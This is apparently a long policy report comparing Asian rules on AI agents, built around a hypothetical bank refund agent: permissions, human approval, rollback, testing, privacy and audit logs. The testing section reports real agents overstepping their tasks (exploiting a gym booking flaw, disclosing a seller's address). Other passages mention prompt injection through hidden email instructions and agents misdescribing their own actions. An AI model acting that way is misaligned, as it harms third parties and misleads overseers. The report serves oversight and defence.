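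What an agent can do also depends on how it connects to its tools. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to other software. Otsuka and colleagues warn that once an agent has logged in to an MCP server, it can use every tool there, because the protocol doesn't check credentials for each one. If the address-change tool sits on the same server as the refund tool, the bank has to add its own barrier between them. IMDA suggests permitting only approved servers and filtering the data that passes through them.

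A list of permitted tools is much less useful for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A browser, for example, is a single tool, but it lets the agent do almost anything a person could do with one.

The general laws let companies choose which tools their agents may use, though official advice covers part of that choice. China and Singapore both warn users about add-on skills, small packages that give an agent new abilities and may contain malicious code.

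#### The approval point

An approval point is a step at which the agent must stop until a named person agrees. IMDA recommends considering one before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its normal work. It gives payments as an example of an irreversible action, which suggests that an employee should approve every refund. But IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement:

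- A person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent asks for approval at significant steps, such as any payment.
- The agent asks only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.
- The agent acts without approval, and a person may audit its work later.

IMDA doesn't say which level suits refunds or what amount should require approval. A bank could let its agent refund $40 without approval, require approval for $400, and still follow the framework.

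Approval works best if the payment system enforces it. The agent submits the refund, the system holds it and asks the employee to approve it, and the money moves only after the employee agrees. IMDA advises keeping these requests short and clear about the risk, and suggests asking for written reasons in high-risk cases. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action, even when angry customers create pressure to allow it.

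Few binding AI rules require human approval. South Korea requires oversight of high-impact AI, but that duty probably doesn't cover an agent that issues refunds. CSA and IMDA both recommend checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions, CSA in its advisory on a popular agent program.

#### Stop and rollback

To stop an agent, the bank has to revoke its credentials, block its tools and hold whatever it has already submitted. If the bank only switches off the model, 60 refunds already waiting in the payment system may still go out. IMDA recommends that companies design ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline and limit the damage it can do. South Korea's ministry expects the person overseeing high-impact AI to have the authority to intervene.

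Rolling back an agent's actions is harder. The bank can restore an overwritten record from a copy, but recovering a refund may require a new transaction and perhaps the recipient's cooperation. It can't unsend an email that disclosed somebody's address. IMDA therefore asks companies to consider, before they choose a job for an agent, whether its actions can be reversed.

China's government wants developers to build tools that can detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour, but this is an industry goal that individual companies are not required to meet. India's data protection rules will require measures such as backups so that a company can keep processing personal data after a security failure. Backups can help restore damaged records, but they cannot recover money that has left the bank.

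### Why an approval may add little

Automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system because it has usually been right, makes human approval a weaker safeguard than it appears.

Suppose the agent proposes 400 refunds a day and 1 percent of them are wrong. An employee who spends 30 seconds on each needs three hours and 20 minutes a day, and should approve 396 of them. After a few weeks, the employee has good reason to expect the next refund to be correct. If the employee catches one of the four errors each day, the bank uses more than three hours of staff time to prevent one bad refund, and it has a record of a person approving the other three.

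Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 percent and 46 percent. Bank employees reviewing refunds may do better because refunds are easier to judge than mammograms, but they are also likely to be more bored, which could make them less attentive.

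In any case, the employee may not have the information to catch an error. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, the employee can check whether the summary justifies a refund but not whether it is true. The model's written reasoning doesn't solve this, since IMDA cautions that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. If the screen showed the two charges directly from the account system, the employee could check the summary against them.

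To counter automation bias, IMDA mainly recommends asking for fewer approvals and reserving them for actions that matter. It also recommends training reviewers in how agents typically fail, choosing reviewers who know the subject, and auditing their decisions. Version 1.5 suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes and how long they take to decide, which can help identify reviewers who approve everything without reading it.

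A low rejection rate can mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that the reviewer misses them. A bank could find out which by planting a few refunds it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer stops. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to test screeners.

Other official advice relies more on the reviewer. CSA's discussion paper on agents advises users to review approval prompts carefully, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. That is sensible, but a reviewer's attention is likely to lapse. Japan's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business name automation bias as a risk and ask companies to guard against over-reliance on AI.

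IMDA also worries that, over time, employees who never process refunds themselves may lose the knowledge they need to recognise a bad one, and that the bank may then struggle to continue if the agent fails. Human approval is therefore a poor substitute for the earlier controls, such as a cap in the payment system, which works equally well however many refunds are processed in a day.

### Testing agents before they go live

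AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes three initiatives that IMDA announced on 14 October 2026. The most relevant to the refund agent is a guide called the *Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability*. Companies using it identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting.

The guide tells testers to examine everything an agent does during a task as well as the final output. An agent might refund the right charge after opening 30 other customers' accounts, and a test of the refund alone would pass it. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described real cases of agents that went too far in completing a task. One exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. Another, handling an online sale, gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a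 visit without telling the seller.

A useful test for the bank would include actions the agent must not be able to take. Testers could ask it to open a mortgage file, send it an email with hidden instructions, or submit a large refund while the approver is away. It is more reassuring if the file system blocks access to the mortgage file than if the agent declines to open it, since the agent may answer differently next time.

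The second initiative, run by the AI Verify Foundation, accredits firms that test AI. The first five are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and follows a review of a firm's technical, operational and financial condition. It covers specific skills, so the bank would still have to check that a firm can test agents that make payments. It also doesn't certify the agents a firm tests.

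The third is a taskforce of more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI. It will work on defending the infocomm and media sector against attacks that use AI, and plans to publish guidelines in the first half of 2027. The bank isn't in that sector but depends on telecommunications companies that are.

None of the three requires companies to test, but they make it easier for a company in Singapore to learn what careful testing involves and who can do it.

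### China's advice on OpenClaw and its later policy

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that can manage email, files and calendars on a user's computer. In early 2026 it spread quickly in China, where people nicknamed it "lobster". Many users gave it wide access, and many installations were directly exposed to the internet.

Chinese authorities published three sets of advice within two weeks. On 10 March the national cyber emergency centre warned that the default security settings of the AI agent OpenClaw were weak. TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the centre listed stolen credentials, accidental deletion of data and malicious plugins among the dangers. On 11 March a vulnerability database under the industry ministry issued "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that they cover uses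 including office work and financial trading, and recommend official updates, strict limits on internet exposure and least privilege. Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026) reports that the emergency centre and an industry association followed on 22 March with recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers.

Singapore's advice is much the same. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* recommends running the program from an account with few privileges, blocking its access to financial records, updating it promptly, changing its credentials regularly and installing skills only from trusted sources. IMDA went further in a May 2026 case study, advising companies not to use unmodified OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. A bank that followed Singapore's advice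 would also be following most of China's, and the reverse is probably true.

The countries differ more in the measures that accompany their advice than in the advice itself. China also banned OpenClaw from government computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The ban directly affects government offices, but for the bank's Shanghai branch it is only a sign of official concern.

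Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator, state planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued guidelines in May 2026 to promote agents and standardise their use. The guidelines, which the China newsletter Sinocism published in translation, cover agents in general rather than one program. They treat safety and reliability as minimum requirements for developing agents. They also call for standards on security, data exchange and certification, and for agents that can recognise and connect to one another.

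These guidelines are policy and set no fines, but they support mandatory standards for agents in fields such as health care, transport, media and public security. Finance isn't among the examples, although the wording allows for other fields. If such standards are adopted, a company in China could face detailed technical requirements for its agents while a company in Singapore still had only recommendations.

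### Guidance elsewhere

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner has also warned about OpenClaw and similar agents, because they may ask for extensive permissions and then act autonomously. *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*, a notice from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, repeats the warning and tells users not to install OpenClaw on machines connected to the campus network. This rule is stricter than general advice to be careful, and the university can enforce it because it owns the network.

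The commissioner's earlier model framework for AI recommends more human oversight for riskier uses, and a person in control of the decision for the riskiest. Guidance in Australia, India and Japan also supports human control of AI, mostly as a principle that companies must turn into settings themselves. The table sets the nearest privacy rule on access beside an official text on human oversight:

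| Jurisdiction | Binding privacy rule on access | Human oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Reasonable steps to protect personal information | Guidance for AI Adoption includes human control among its six practices |
| China | Reasonable permissions for handling personal data | Guidelines of May 2026 seek tools to interrupt and block agents |
| Hong Kong | All practicable steps to protect personal data | Model framework recommends oversight in proportion to risk |
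| India | Measures to control access, from May 2027 | AI Governance Guidelines include human oversight among their principles |
| Japan | Necessary and appropriate security measures | AI Guidelines for Business suggest human judgment at suitable points |
| Singapore | Reasonable security arrangements | IMDA recommends approval at significant checkpoints |
| South Korea | Minimum access needed for the work | Binding duty, but only for high-impact AI |

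The rules on access differ more in wording than in their likely effect. A bank that limited its agent to one customer's card account would satisfy the strictest rule in the table and would have little reason to loosen the limit elsewhere. Approval practices may vary more, because an extra approver costs money every day and, outside South Korea's high-impact category, the texts in the table let the bank decide how many approvers it needs.

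### Do countries disagree about agent identity?

Otsuka and colleagues compare rules on AI identity in the European Union, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore. They argue that these jurisdictions disagree about what problem the rules should solve, and that harmonising the rules wouldn't remove the disagreement. In their account, the EU wants people to know when they are dealing with AI or its output. China labels AI-generated content and keeps an official record of public AI services. Japan relies on voluntary principles, and Singapore addresses how companies control and authenticate agents.

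These rules differ between countries, but most of them aren't about the identity of agents. A label on a generated picture shows viewers that AI made it, and a registration shows the government which company offers a service. Neither identifies which of a bank's agents issued a refund or who authorised it. A country can want all three kinds of information, so a rule on one is weak evidence that it disagrees with its neighbours about the others.

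Otsuka and colleagues' example of a conflict is also weaker than it sounds. They say an agent could satisfy the EU's transparency rules and still violate China's labelling rules, which means a company may need two labels. The rules would structurally conflict only if one jurisdiction prohibited what the other required, and they don't identify such a case.

Governments that have directly addressed the security of agents mostly agree on it. China's advice on OpenClaw in March 2026 recommended least privilege, as Singapore's did, but the paper's comparison omits it. The comparison also leaves out Australia, Hong Kong, India and South Korea. China's May guidelines, published after the paper, cover agents' ability to recognise one another, which is close to the problem that Singapore's agencies describe.

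It is more accurate to say that some governments began with AI content and others with access to company systems, and that few have written binding rules for the identity of an agent inside a company. They could still come to disagree, for instance if China required agents to carry an identity that the state could check while Singapore left the matter to each company. The bank would then need a different identity system in Shanghai.

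## Privacy rules on data use, automated decisions and transfers abroad

A narrow set of tools limits what the refund agent can do, but not why it reads a file or where the contents go. Privacy rules cover those gaps by requiring the bank to use personal data only for the purpose it was collected for, give customers certain rights when software makes decisions about them, and meet conditions before sending their data abroad.

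### When an agent combines records

Suppose the customer with the duplicate card fee also has a mortgage and a travel insurance policy with the bank. The agent finds the two charges. It then opens the mortgage application, which lists the customer's income, and an insurance claim that mentions an illness. It concludes that the customer disputes fees when short of money, and refuses the refund.

The customer disclosed the income to get a mortgage. Under purpose limitation, an organisation may use personal data only for the purpose it collected the data for, or a closely related one, unless it has consent or another legal ground. This limit applies even though the bank owns all of these files and the agent may have had permission to open them.

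Ordinary permissions don't enforce limits on why data is used, because they only control who may open a file. A card record that is fine to use for checking a refund may be off limits for deciding whom to offer a loan. Among employees, such uses mostly stay separate because different departments handle them, but one agent may work for several departments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) therefore separates an agent's right to read data from its right to draw inferences, use tools and take actions.

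The agent may infer that the customer is short of money, and the inference may be wrong. If the agent saves it, another agent may later treat it as an ordinary record. Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), regards generating such an inference as a new collection of personal information, so the bank would have to justify making the inference as well as reading the data behind it.

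The grounds for using data in a new way differ across the seven jurisdictions. Legitimate interests, a ground best known from European law, lets an organisation use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the person. Only two of the seven have a general version of this ground.

| Jurisdiction | When the bank may use data for a new purpose | Legitimate interests |
| --- | --- | --- |
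| Australia | Consent, a related purpose the customer would reasonably expect, or another exception | No |
| China | Fresh consent, or another listed ground such as necessity for a contract | No |
| Hong Kong | Express consent, unless the new purpose is directly related to the old one | No |
| India | From May 2027, consent or a use listed in the Act | No, although the Act calls its list "legitimate uses" |
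| Japan | Consent or an exception, if the use goes beyond the purpose the bank specified | No |
| Singapore | Consent, deemed consent or an exception, such as business improvement | Yes, after an assessment |
| South Korea | A reasonably related use, separate consent or another legal basis | Yes, if the bank's interest clearly outweighs the customer's rights |

Reading the card record to settle a card complaint should be lawful everywhere, but reading the mortgage file for the same complaint is hard to defend in any jurisdiction. A fraud check across several products could be lawful without consent in Singapore but require consent in Shanghai. To rely on legitimate interests in Singapore, the bank has to assess the use beforehand, so an agent that opens another file halfway through a complaint is not covered unless the bank has already assessed that kind of use.

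A rule from the 1990s in Hong Kong's privacy ordinance restricts "matching procedures". In these, software compares data about ten or more people that an organisation collected for different purposes, and the result could be used against them. The organisation needs each person's consent or the privacy commissioner's. Before acting against someone on the basis of a match, it must normally give them written reasons and seven days to object. A bank's agent that routinely checked refund claims against mortgage files could well fall under this rule.

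The bank can handle most of this with one control. It labels each data source with its permitted purposes, attaches the purpose "card refund" to the complaint, and has the database reject requests for data not labeled for that purpose. It could use the strictest labels in every city and lose little, since a refund agent rarely needs a mortgage file.

### Using old complaints to improve the agent

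The bank may also want to train the agent on past complaints. Customers wrote them to get their money back, so training is arguably a new purpose. South Korea and Japan both changed their laws on such reuse in 2026.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its PIPA amendment on 20 August. According to BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), a company will be able to reuse lawfully collected data to develop or improve AI if the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) approves and the company meets three requirements. First, anonymised or pseudonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose. Second, the company must have safeguards. Third, the project must serve the public interest, protect people or bring a social benefit, with a clearly low risk of unjustified harm. The English summary in PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly*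 (2026) is looser because it joins the first requirement and the public interest with "or", which suggests that either is enough. BKL's account is safer to rely on because it follows the articles of the bill.

A refund agent would struggle to meet these requirements, because the bank could probably replace names and account numbers and still have usable complaints, and BKL advises companies not to rely on business efficiency alone. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so not before late February 2027. IAPP's *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* criticises the amendment for moving the decision about reuse from companies to the regulator, and questions who will oversee the regulator. The regulator's approval would at least give a bank some certainty, but the bank would have to apply for each project and undergo later inspections.

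Japan chose a general exception to consent over case-by-case approval. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) explains that companies will be able to share personal data without consent solely for "statistical creation", which includes AI training, if the activity is low-risk and of a kind specified in the regulator's rules. The recipient can't pass the data on or use it for anything else. Some other uses will also no longer need consent, including those clearly necessary to perform a contract. The changes take effect on a date the cabinet will set, no later than 17 July 2028.

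Neither reform lets a live agent search a customer's unrelated files. The two countries punish misuse very differently. Japan's new surcharge applies only if, among other conditions, the violation harmed people significantly, affected more than 1,000 of them and brought the company money. The amount corresponds to what the company received, and a bank usually earns nothing when its agent reads too many files. MLex's *South Korea's revised privacy rules take effect with tougher penalties* (2026) reports that South Korea's maximum penalty rose to 10 percent of total revenue on 11 September 2026 for repeat violations, breaches affecting at least 10 million people and breaches after a company ignored a corrective order. The previous maximum was 3 percent, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in South Korea*. A bank in Seoul therefore risks a far larger penalty under the privacy act than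 under the AI Basic Act, whose maximum fine is 30 million won.

### What a customer can demand after a refusal

Now suppose the agent uses only the card record, but misreads the second charge as a late fee and refuses a $35 refund. No employee looks at the case. Customers everywhere can complain to the bank, and their contract still entitles them to the money. Privacy law adds the following:

| Jurisdiction | Explanation of the refusal | Right to avoid an automated decision |
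| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | No individual explanation; the privacy policy must describe significant kinds of decision from 10 December 2026 | No |
| China | Yes, if the decision has a major effect | Yes, if software alone made a decision with a major effect |
| Hong Kong | No, but the customer can get a copy of the data | No; guidance recommends a human for significant decisions |
| India | No, but from May 2027 the customer can get a summary of the data and its processing | No |
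| Japan | No, but the customer can see the data and have the bank stop unlawful use | No |
| Singapore | No, but the customer can ask how the bank used the data in the past year | No |
| South Korea | Yes, if a fully automated system decided | Yes, if the effect is significant, unless consent, a contract or a law provides the basis |

#### China and South Korea

The rights over automated decisions in China's Personal Information Protection Law depend on how much a decision affects the person. Refusing a loan would probably qualify, but refusing a $35 refund probably wouldn't. Automated decisions of any size must be transparent and fair, and companies may not use them to give customers unreasonably different prices or terms. An agent that refunds wealthy customers but refuses identical claims from others could therefore breach the law, whatever the amount.

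South Korea added its rights over automated decisions in a 2023 amendment. Asia Business Daily's *3% Fine on Sales for Personal Data Breach* gives job interviews and the selection of welfare recipients as examples of decisions that people can refuse or have explained. If the agent decides the refund under the card agreement, the customer probably can't reject the decision because of the exception for contracts, but can still ask for an explanation and have the bank consider objections.

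Since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, the bank would do better to have the agent choose from a fixed list of reasons, each linked to a clause in the refund policy and to the charge. In this case, an employee who opened the linked charge would see that it wasn't a late fee.

#### Australia's disclosure duty

From 10 December 2026, Australian Privacy Principle 1.7 requires an organisation to describe certain automated decisions in its privacy policy. The requirement applies if the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, the program uses personal information about a person, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests.

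OAIC's *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* gives an example close to the refund agent, in which a company contracts a software firm to approve or decline refunds automatically. The example shows that the company has "arranged for" the program, even though another firm wrote it. It doesn't establish that every refund is significant. According to the regulator, a significant effect must be more than trivial and able to influence the person's circumstances considerably. This depends partly on who the person is, since losing $35 is a nuisance to most customers but leaves a few without groceries for a week.

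The bank writes one policy for all its customers, so it has little reason to leave out refunds. The policy must list the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decision it makes alone, and the kinds it helps an employee make. The policy doesn't have to reveal confidential commercial information.

In Australia, the duty applies even when an employee takes part in the decision. OAIC's examples include a loan officer who almost always follows a program's risk score and a scholarship panel that is free to ignore a program's ranking. In China and South Korea, the right to refuse an automated decision doesn't apply if a person really makes the decision, so a bank has a legal reason to add a human reviewer in those countries but not at its Sydney branch.

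The duty neither prohibits automated decisions nor creates a general right to human review, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. A customer could learn from the policy that software decides refunds, but not why it refused theirs. OAIC asks companies to word the policy so that people can contest decisions, but this guidance is not binding.

OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) confirms that the duty covers every decision made from the start date, even if the program or data is older. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) recommends listing every program involved in decisions, including third-party tools, which will be the hard part for many companies. OAIC also seems readier to use its powers. On 3 December it announced its first infringement and compliance notices under new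 powers (OAIC, 2026).

#### The lighter rules

In Singapore, Japan, India and Hong Kong, customers' rights mostly cover their data rather than the reasons for decisions about them. Data rights can still be useful. For example, a customer in Singapore who asked how a bank had used their data might learn that its AI agent had read their mortgage file, if the bank itself knew that.

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner issued an alert on AI agents in March 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in Singapore and Hong Kong* (2026), the alert recommends keeping a human involved in decisions that significantly affect individuals. The commissioner also checked 60 organisations, 95 percent of which used AI in daily operations, and found no breach of the privacy ordinance. The checks covered AI use in general, so they are weak evidence about agents.

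India's new rights under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act depend on the Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints from customers unhappy with the bank's answer. The government invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026, but as of 14 November it had not finalised the appointments, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

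The Act's second stage, which began that same week, lets companies apply to the Board to become consent managers, intermediaries through which people give and withdraw consent. *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) dates this stage to 13 November, while the Delhi government's table, *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*, gives 14 November. The Delhi table has the main duties starting on 14 May 2027, but Mondaq's *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act* gives 12 May, so 12 May is the safer date for a bank to be ready.

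### One prompt from three cities

To decide a refund, the agent sends its model a prompt with the customer's name, card account, recent charges and complaint. If the model runs in the United States, the bank may be exporting personal data each time the agent sends such a prompt. The steps the bank needs to take before sending the prompt differ between Sydney, Mumbai and Shanghai.

#### Sydney

Australian law distinguishes using data abroad from disclosing it. OAIC's *Sending personal information overseas* explains that an organisation discloses data when it makes the data accessible to outsiders and gives up effective control over how they handle it. If a bank sends personal data in prompts to an overseas model host that may only answer the prompts and must then delete them, the bank can argue that this is a use. If the host may keep the prompts and train on them, it is probably a disclosure.

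Before disclosing data, the bank must take reasonable steps, usually through a contract, to ensure that the host follows the Australian principles. The bank also remains accountable for what the host does, according to OAIC's *Chapter 8 APP 8 Cross border disclosure of personal information*. Both rules have exceptions. The bank doesn't normally need consent to disclose data for the purpose it was collected for. If practicable, its privacy policy must name the countries where overseas recipients are likely to be located.

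#### Mumbai

India's 2011 rules still apply to sensitive data, including bank account and card details, until May 2027. The bank may send such data abroad if the recipient protects it equally well and either the customer has consented or a contract with the customer requires the transfer. Consent is the safer choice because the bank could answer a complaint without a foreign model, which makes it harder to argue that the contract requires the transfer.

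India's new data protection Act permits transfers abroad unless the government restricts them. Stocktwits' *Government notifies DPDP rules, sets 18-month roadmap for data protection regime* (2025) reports that the government can attach conditions to transfers, and that large data fiduciaries must keep certain categories of data, specified by the government, inside India. A large bank could therefore start lawfully sending data to a foreign model and later have to stop. Banking rules are already stricter, because India's central bank has required payment data to be stored in the country since 2018.

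#### Shanghai

The Shanghai branch has the most to do. It must assess the impact of the transfer in advance and tell customers who will receive their data and why. If it relies on consent, it needs separate consent for the export. It also needs an official route, and rules from March 2024 determine which:

- If the branch exports sensitive data about fewer than 10,000 people in a calendar year, it can sign the government's standard contract with the host and file it, or obtain a certification.
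- At 10,000 people or more, it must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China.
- A critical infrastructure operator needs the security assessment for any number of people.

Financial account details count as sensitive, so the branch can't use the exemption for small exports of ordinary data. If 40 different customers complained each day, it would export the details of 10,000 people in 250 days. The rules also exempt exports that are genuinely necessary to carry out a contract with the customer, such as an international payment, but the branch can refund a local card fee without using a model in another country.

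#### The other four

Singapore requires personal data sent abroad to receive protection comparable to its own, which a contract can provide. Hong Kong never brought the transfer section of its ordinance into force, so its commissioner can only recommend contract terms. Japan requires consent for a transfer to a third party abroad, unless the recipient's country or the recipient's own safeguards meet Japanese standards. Japan's regulator warned in 2023 that entering personal data into a generative AI service without consent could break the law if the provider used the data for anything beyond producing the answer, such as training. Japan's 2026 reform bill is also likely to affect model hosts directly, because it includes obligations for data processors, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan APPI reform key changes* (2026).

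South Korea lets companies send personal data abroad with the person's separate consent or on several other grounds. One of these covers outsourced processing that a contract with the customer requires, if the company discloses it. In April 2025 the country's privacy regulator, the PIPC, found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts to another company in China without their consent, and told DeepSeek to delete them.

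### A setting, a separate deployment or another model

The bank can handle most of these differences by changing only settings or paperwork. It can restrict data by purpose, send refusals to an employee in Seoul, update its Australian privacy policy, and buy a version of the model whose host neither keeps prompts nor trains on them. That last choice helps in both Sydney and Tokyo. A&O Shearman warns that complying with European law would still leave several Japanese requirements unmet.

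Removing names and account numbers before a prompt leaves the country reduces the risk but may not end the legal duty. The bank still holds the key that links each case to a customer, and in China, data that can be linked back this way is still personal data. Unusual details in a complaint may also identify the person who wrote it.

Shanghai is the clearest case for a separate deployment. A standard contract may be enough for a small trial, but a busy refund agent needs a government assessment whose outcome the bank can't control, so it is simpler to process the prompts in mainland China. Mumbai may also need a separate deployment if the government specifies that the bank's data must stay in India. Sydney, Singapore and Hong Kong have no comparable reason for one.

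A separate deployment can require a different model. Many closed models run only on their developers' computers or those of a few cloud companies, and some leading American developers don't offer theirs in mainland China. The Shanghai branch may therefore need a Chinese model or one it can install on its own machines. That model will make different mistakes, so the bank has to repeat its tests there and may want a lower refund limit until it knows how the model behaves.

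## Records that companies must keep of what agents do

A bank that runs one model in Shanghai and another in Sydney needs good records to learn which mistakes each makes. An audit log is a time-stamped record that lets an investigator reconstruct what an agent did and under what authority. Binding rules in India, China and South Korea set minimum periods for keeping logs, but their drafters had networks and human staff in mind, and it's often unclear whether the rules cover a prompt or a model's reasoning.

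### Why an ordinary system log is not enough

When the agent refunds a fee, the payment system might record only that at 10:42:17 the account "svc-refunds" changed charge 88213 from "posted" to "refunded". That might be enough if an employee had made the refund, because a manager could ask the employee about it. But the line doesn't record the instruction the agent was following, who authorised it or what else the agent did first. The line would be the same whether the customer had complained honestly, a fraudster had hidden instructions in an email, or the agent had opened 30 other accounts before finding the right one.

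Questioning the agent afterwards is unreliable. Otsuka and colleagues point out that agents may keep no memory between sessions and that the same model can respond differently to the same input. Running the complaint again may therefore not reproduce the mistake. Thousands of copies of one agent can also run at once, so the log has to identify the copy that acted.

### One refund, field by field

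A fuller entry for a A$35 refund in Sydney could look like this, with invented names and numbers:

| Field | Sample entry | What an investigator can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry number | SYD-20261204-00317 | Whether entries are missing |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 10:42:17, UTC+11 | The order of events across systems |
| Agent | refund-agent, copy 0412 | Which running copy acted |
| Versions | Model 5.1, instructions v31, refund policy v8 | Whether an update came just before a mistake |
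| Instruction | Complaint 55102, received by email at 09:58 | What the agent was responding to |
| Authority | Standing permission P-17 from the head of card disputes; token valid 10:40 to 10:50 | Who allowed such refunds, and whether the permission was still valid |
| Purpose | Card refund | Whether the agent could lawfully use the data |
| Data opened | One card account, last 60 days of charges | Whether the agent read more than it needed |
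| Tool calls | Read charges: two fees of A$35. Look up policy: clause 4.2. Refund charge 88213: accepted. Draft reply: saved | The steps that led to the payment |
| Refused attempts | None | Whether the agent tried something outside its limits |
| Reason | Code D1, duplicate of charge 88212 | Whether the facts support the refund |
| Approval | Not needed below A$50 | Who agreed, or why nobody had to |
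| Outcome | A$35 returned to the original card | What to reverse if the refund was wrong |
| Seal | Digest of this entry and the one before | Whether somebody altered the log |

For an A$400 refund, the approval field would also contain the employee's name, what the approval screen showed and how long the employee took to decide.

The seal is a short code that software calculates from the entry and the previous seal. Anyone who changes an old entry breaks every seal after it. A person with control of the whole log could recalculate all the seals, so the bank should regularly copy the latest one to a system that the log's administrators can't change.

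The payment system and other tools should write most of these fields, because an agent that writes its own log might misdescribe what it did. If the refund agent hands the payment to a second agent, both need to record the same complaint number so that their records can be linked.

### The Singapore Consensus and China's Framework 2.0

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed international advice on such logs. It was published in July after a meeting in Singapore in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI developers and government institutes. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. The third, auditability, means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a task and afterwards.

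The companion report divides responsibility for logging between developers and deployers. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. Those traces include how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the audit trail coherent.

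The sample entry follows most of this advice but contains a reason code instead of the model's written reasoning. Written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and some developers give customers only a summary of it. It can still give investigators a lead. For example, if it mentions an instruction that the customer never wrote, somebody may have hidden text in the email. Google's approach, which the companion report uses as an example, is to record intermediate reasoning where feasible. A bank could reasonably keep the reasoning for a few months and the rest of the entry for longer.

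Some companies already provide parts of such a log. According to Bengio and colleagues, Alibaba Cloud records each time someone creates, changes or retrieves an agent's credentials. OpenAI has proposed an action ledger for users. In it, the bank's customer might see "opened your card account, refunded A$35".

In its AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee tells operators to "maintain operational logs for large model services, including system and user activities", as quoted by Bengio and colleagues. The framework is guidance and has no penalties of its own, although Bengio and colleagues describe the instruction as a mandate. "User activities" would naturally include prompts, and "system activities" would include tool calls, but the instruction refers to model services and may not cover an agent in a bank's back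 office. China's emergency centre asked for complete operational logs in its advice on OpenClaw.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. That is a fair description of the advice, but binding law lags behind it. The binding rule they cite, from the European Union, covers only high-risk AI systems. The log duties that already bind companies in India, China and South Korea require less than the audit trails described.

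### The binding duties

| Rule | What the company records | How long | Where | Who may demand it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India: CERT-In Directions | Logs of all computer systems | Rolling 180 days | India | CERT-In |
| India: privacy rules, from May 2027 | Access logs, plus personal data and logs of its processing | One year | No general rule | Data Protection Board and authorised officials |
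| China: Cybersecurity Law | Network operation and security events | At least six months | Not specified for logs as such | Internet regulator, police and sector regulators |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law | Impact assessments and records of higher-risk processing | At least three years | Not specified for these records as such | Authorities responsible for personal data |
| South Korea: privacy security standards | Each access to personal data | At least one year, or two for larger or more sensitive systems | Not specified | PIPC |
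| South Korea: privacy security standards | Each grant, change or removal of access rights | At least three years | Not specified | PIPC |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Evidence of measures for high-impact AI | Five years | Not specified | Ministry of Science and ICT |

#### India

CERT-In is India's national agency for cyber incidents. Its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) have the widest scope, applying to practically every company. A company must report an incident within six hours and hand over its logs with the report. It must also hand over logs whenever CERT-In orders it to, and synchronise its clocks with official Indian time. Violations can lead to up to a year in prison or a fine, which Parliament raised in 2023 from 100,000 to 10 million rupees.

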